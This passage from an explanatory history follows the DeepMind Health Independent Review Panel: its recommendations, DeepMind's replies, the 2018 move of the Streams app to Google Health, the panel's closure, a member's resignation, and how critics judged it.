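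The panel then asked what would happen to DeepMind's promises if Alphabet ordered it to break them, or if a new chief executive disagreed with them. The law would still apply, but much of what the panel had praised was voluntary, and the panel asked, "Could this all be ended?" It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments, including those that were not legally binding, last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

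### What DeepMind did with the advice

DeepMind accepted most of the recommendations, and the second report followed up on those from the first. The table lists the main ones and their status in June 2018.

| What the panel asked for | DeepMind's reply | Result by June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all contracts with public bodies (2017) | Agreed | Contracts with four NHS trusts online, lightly redacted |
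| Fix the security flaws (2017) | Agreed | Some fixes finished, others planned; no second test |
| Develop a strategy for public engagement (2017) | Agreed | Patient group and public events, but no full plan |
| Address public fears about links with Google (2017) | Promised a clearer website | Little progress, in the panel's view |
| Consider the effects on staff monitoring and lawsuits (2017) | Streams is like existing hospital systems | No new study |
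| Explain the business model (2018) | Still developing it | Not published |
| Make voluntary promises last under new leaders or owners (2018) | No direct answer | No mechanism announced |

Public engagement improved most. DeepMind recruited more than 50 patients and carers to advise it, and Simon Denegri, a public involvement expert hired by the panel, thought the company led its field. The panel still found the group too uniform in ethnic and social background, and objected that DeepMind paid members in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which are less useful than cash to poorer people. The panel also found that DeepMind had done no better than the year before at explaining its relationship with Google.

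Some of the smaller changes probably made Streams safer. After Hu-Tech's first review, DeepMind added a warning for when a phone loses its signal. It also gave clinicians three responses to choose from when the app asked whether they would see a patient, in place of an ambiguous yes-or-no button. An outside reviewer could do this useful work without any power over the company because DeepMind had its own reasons to want a better app.

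The panel was less careful in checking the security fixes. In 2017 it had particularly endorsed First Base's advice to keep testing regularly. A year later it wrote that DeepMind had "now dealt with these issues" and that it saw no need for another audit. Yet DeepMind's update, printed on the same page, listed several fixes as planned, and one was waiting for changes to other companies' software. The panel had taken the company's word for something it could have tested, though this probably did little harm because the flaws were minor.

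The panel was also still waiting for proof that Streams helped patients. DeepMind had provided promising early figures, and the panel rightly declined to judge the app before a full evaluation. Rosalind Raine, who was leading that evaluation at the Royal Free, had been one of the DeepMind clinical advisers who signed the company's complaint about Powles and Hodson. The panel printed DeepMind's response, which named her, without mentioning this. A monitoring committee that included patients was overseeing the evaluation, but a panel concerned with independence should have pointed out the connection.

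The public worried most about whether Google could get at the records. The panel wrote in 2017 that "as far as we can ascertain" DeepMind did not share its data with Google. It based this on contracts, conversations and documents from DeepMind. First Base had looked for weaknesses in the systems but had not traced where the data went. The tamper-proof log that the panel praised might have settled that question, because it would have recorded every use of a patient's data for hospitals to check. DeepMind had promised the first steps for late 2017 but was still building the log in June 2018.

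King (2018) gave DeepMind's formal answer to the second report in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. He wrote that DeepMind was working on its business model and would share its ideas later. He said it had first wanted to prove that its technology helped patients and cut costs. He did not explain what "never be connected" meant. He responded to the question of whether DeepMind could keep its promises by offering more clarity about the "binding legal frameworks" behind its work with the NHS. But the panel had already accepted that the law would bind DeepMind, and had asked about the promises that only DeepMind's goodwill supported. It still had no answer five months later, when DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google.

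## How the health panel ended and how members and critics judged it

Google launched a new division, Google Health, on 8 November 2018. Five days later DeepMind announced, in a post titled *Scaling Streams with Google*, that the team behind Streams would join the division. The team would stay in London under Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon, but Google Health was based in California. Its head, David Feinberg, had run one of the largest private health groups in the United States. Hassabis said the move would help DeepMind bring its technology to the wider world faster. DeepMind also planned to turn Streams, which had contained no AI, into an "AI assistant" for doctors and nurses, according to The Verge's *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app* (2018).

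Hodson found through freedom of information requests that partner hospitals had three days' notice of the change. DeepMind refused to tell him when it had begun discussing the merger. It said the gap between telling the hospitals and telling the public was short "in the interests of transparency". That accounts for the short gap but doesn't explain why DeepMind told the hospitals so late.

Separately, a person close to the situation told the *Financial Times*, whose story BIIA reposted, that DeepMind would wind up the panel. A company spokesperson then said the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit what was now "a global effort". Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind had confirmed it would scrap the panel "at least in its current form", which left open the possibility of a successor.

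DeepMind's explanation has some merit, since a group of British public figures would have been an odd choice to oversee hospitals in America. But the four hospital trusts with Streams contracts were all in England. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had also expected the business to grow abroad, and wrote in June that its principles were "not UK exclusive". Google could have kept the panel for the British work or recruited foreign members. When DeepMind announced the completed transfer in September 2019, it did not mention the panel or a replacement.

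Five months before the announcement, the panel had advised DeepMind Health to make its promises last under new leaders or owners, and suggested "entrenching its separation from Alphabet and DeepMind more robustly". It also wanted the company to specify what data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet. DeepMind Health instead lost what separation it had. The panel had worried that Alphabet might order the division to break a promise, but Alphabet could simply move the division. Sam Smith of medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, told The Verge that DeepMind had insisted it would not hand over data, but nothing in that promise stopped Alphabet from handing over the whole health division.

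DeepMind had set up the panel voluntarily. Shortly before the panel published its June report, three new members joined for one-year terms: the barrister David Lock, Maxine Mackintosh of the network One HealthTech, and Jeremy Taylor of the patient charity coalition National Voices. DeepMind announced the move to Google before their terms ended.

Several outlets had covered the health panel's closure in November 2018. In April 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, in *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*, that the panel had faced persistent disputes about its effectiveness. This added a reason to doubt that geography fully explained the closure. DeepMind's November statement had not mentioned a dispute with the panel. Earlier in April, Google had dissolved its new external AI advisory council, about a week after announcing it, because employees objected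 to some of its members.

### Consent to the transfer, and the end of Streams

DeepMind's main reply to its critics was that the hospitals still had a choice. King told The Verge in November 2018 that no contracts had moved to Google and that "Nothing changes until Trusts consent and undertake any necessary engagement, including with patients." The Royal Free gave a similar assurance to the trade news site Digital Health, adding that a UK data centre held all Streams data.

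DeepMind appears to have kept its word on this. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported that the transfer took another ten months and that five trusts agreed to it: the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare, Taunton and Somerset, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reported that only Yeovil opted out.

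The choice was easier for some trusts than for others. When DeepMind announced the move, only the Royal Free was using Streams with patients. It could have left under a break clause, but it would have lost an app its kidney team relied on, and Smith thought the embarrassment could discourage future projects. Royal Free London said it replaced its agreements "after careful consideration". Taunton and Somerset also moved its contract but had no plans to use the app after a pilot in 2018, Health Business reported.

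The transfer also grew beyond the original plan. In November 2018 the plan was for DeepMind to keep its pure research, including its work on eye disease and breast cancer, and for only the team working on commercial products to leave. By September 2019 the research partnerships with Moorfields, University College London Hospitals and the US Department of Veterans Affairs were also continuing under Google Health. DeepMind said its partners had fully consented. The panel, which might have asked why the plan had changed, no longer existed.

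The hospitals' consent to a new contract could not release DeepMind from what it had told the public. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would at no stage be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". After announcing the merger, DeepMind told the journalist Hodson that turning Streams into a Google service did not mean Google could use the data for its other products. The panel had asked for roughly this clarification in June, when it questioned what "never be connected" meant.

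Julia Powles called that kind of defence "a sleight of hand". She told The Verge that DeepMind had said it would never connect Streams with Google, and that Streams was now a Google product. Her reading fits Suleyman's words better, because his sentence mentioned Google products without any exception and hospitals' patient data was about to run through one. But many people had feared something worse, that Google would combine hospital records with what it knew about people from their searches and emails. There is no evidence that this happened, and the contracts prohibited it.

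Powles drew a narrower conclusion in the story BIIA reposted, saying Suleyman's promise was "meaningless without a contractual back-up". The transfer supports her view. The hospitals kept control of the data because they had contracts, and Yeovil was able to leave, but neither the public, which had no contract, nor the panel could hold DeepMind to the promise. The ICO, which had legal powers to insist, said it expected the measures from its audits to remain in place.

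Streams did not last long at Google. Imperial began introducing it in January 2019, but nearly all NHS trusts had stopped using it by the time Google decided to close it, according to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. The Royal Free still used it and planned to continue for the near future. Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) shows that the news broke in late August 2021, within days of reports that Google was breaking up its health division. Google said the decision to close Streams came before the reorganisation. It preferred to concentrate on Care Studio, a tool for searching patient records that it was testing in American hospitals. Feinberg had just resigned to run another company.

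DeepMind had justified both the merger and the end of the panel by citing its plans to expand Streams worldwide. Less than three years later, the app was barely in use even in England. The panel had worried that hospitals would become too dependent on DeepMind to leave, but most of them left fairly easily, and then the supplier withdrew the product.

### Bracken's resignation and Huppert's defence

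Mike Bracken, a panel member who had previously led the British government's digital service, quit in December 2017, five months after the first report. Several people familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. They said he had asked Suleyman to give its members the accountability and governance powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "no recollection" of the incident.

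DeepMind agreed to pay its reviewers what the NHS pays a non-executive director, but it never gave them a vote on its board's decisions. Non-executive directors sit on a company's board without working in its management. In Britain they have the same legal duties as the other directors, see the board's papers and vote on its decisions. Together they can block a project or replace a chief executive.

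Hodson does not quote Bracken, so the account of the conversation is second-hand. Bracken's early departure is better established. The panel wrote in its June 2018 report that the three new reviewers would replace Bracken, Martin Bromiley and Richard Horton. The report's list of current members still included Bromiley and Horton but not Bracken, which is consistent with his having resigned some months before. The panel gave no reason for his departure, and Huppert thanked all eight of his fellow reviewers in his foreword without mentioning a disagreement.

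That omission is hard to excuse. The panel was free to publish what it liked, and when a member leaves an oversight body because he thinks it is powerless, that is important for the public to know. Readers of the 2018 report would have thought Bracken's term had simply ended. They learned otherwise from a magazine in 2019, when the panel was already closing.

Huppert disagreed with Bracken. He argued to Hodson that the panel had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. Directors do have that duty, so if Bracken had become one, as he wanted, he could have voted against a decision but would usually have had to keep quiet about it afterwards. He would also have owed his loyalty to the company, an awkward position for someone meant to look after patients' interests.

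So the two men were asking for different things, which would have been hard to combine fully. But Huppert's kind of power depends on the company caring about what the reviewers might say. DeepMind did care about the panel's criticism of the app's design and of the company's work with patients, which led to improvements. It cared less about the panel's request for a public business model, which it answered with a promise to share its ideas later. The freedom to speak did not help in November 2018, when members could have publicly condemned the transfer but had no vote on it.

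Huppert had stepped down as chair that summer under a term limit the panel had set for itself. When the news broke, he said he was confident in how Google would handle the data. "People's data remains under the strict control of the NHS hospitals", he told the *Financial Times*, "and that won't change." He was right that the contracts left control with the hospitals. BIIA's copy of the story includes no comment from him on DeepMind's closure of the panel, which he had led for two years.

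### How much the panel could see

Huppert considered the lack of a non-disclosure agreement the panel's strength. But it may also have led DeepMind to tell members less, especially about unfinished products or business plans, because they could repeat anything they heard.

The evidence is mixed on how open DeepMind was with the panel. DeepMind gave the panel's lawyer its unredacted contracts, and it discussed its business model with the panel in detail before it had settled on one, a subject a cautious company would avoid. But the panel had to rely largely on DeepMind's word that no patient data was reaching Google. Quartz reported in July 2017 that the reviewers, despite their special access to DeepMind's systems and staff, did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data. That might mean that DeepMind was holding back, or only that a part-time panel with few AI specialists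 found the subject difficult. The panel met four times a year, as the Science Media Centre noted before the second report, so members depended heavily on what the company chose to show them.

A full account of what went wrong might have settled some of this. A "lessons learned" report on the panel's work was discussed, but no published version has been found. The public record therefore ends with the June 2018 annual report, which the panel wrote before it knew it was closing.

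### Outside verdicts

Much of the research world welcomed the panel at first. In July 2017 the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment, collected three reactions to the first report. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised DeepMind for creating a panel with its own budget, "unfettered access" and no non-disclosure agreements, and said other companies with sensitive data should do the same. Nicola Perrin, who led Understanding Patient Data, a body that promotes public discussion of how the NHS uses records, thought the reviewers had worked hard to show their independence. Aisling Burnand, of the Association of Medical Research Charities, liked their proposal for companies and regulators to discuss difficult data questions early in a product's development.

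All three wrote within days of the first report, and Shah in particular praised the panel's design. The anonymous members later disputed that the panel had the unfettered access he admired. Shah also suggested that future members be chosen through an open application process, but DeepMind kept the final say over appointments. He hoped other companies would copy the panel, but in June 2018 Huppert knew of only one similar arrangement, the Guardian Council at Yoti, a company that makes digital identity software.

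Privacy campaigners were hostile from the start. medConfidential complained that the 2017 report "answers none of the obvious questions" about how DeepMind had come to copy patient records unlawfully, yet devoted plenty of space to criticising doctors' messaging apps and hospitals' computer systems. This was a little unfair, since the panel had commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's role. But medConfidential was right about the main gap, because the panel never decided whether DeepMind should have taken the records.

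Shah and medConfidential could both be right, since he judged how DeepMind had set up the panel and they judged what it had produced on the best-known scandal. The campaigners' view became more common after the transfer to Google. Powles called the transfer "an atrocious breach of trust", and The Verge concluded that DeepMind's boasts of independence from Google now seemed hollow. These critics were attacking DeepMind and Google more than the reviewers, who had warned about the company's owner. But the warning had achieved nothing, which also weakened the case for the panel.

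According to a review in The Wire, Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis also describes the panel as one of a series of failed attempts to govern AI, along with OpenAI's non-profit board and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Mallaby had unusually good access, with more than thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis and more than a hundred other sources. But the reviewers thought his admiration for Hassabis sometimes became advocacy and his treatment of Suleyman felt like "a case already decided". Suleyman had created the health panel and chosen its first members, so the book may be harder on it than a more neutral account would be.
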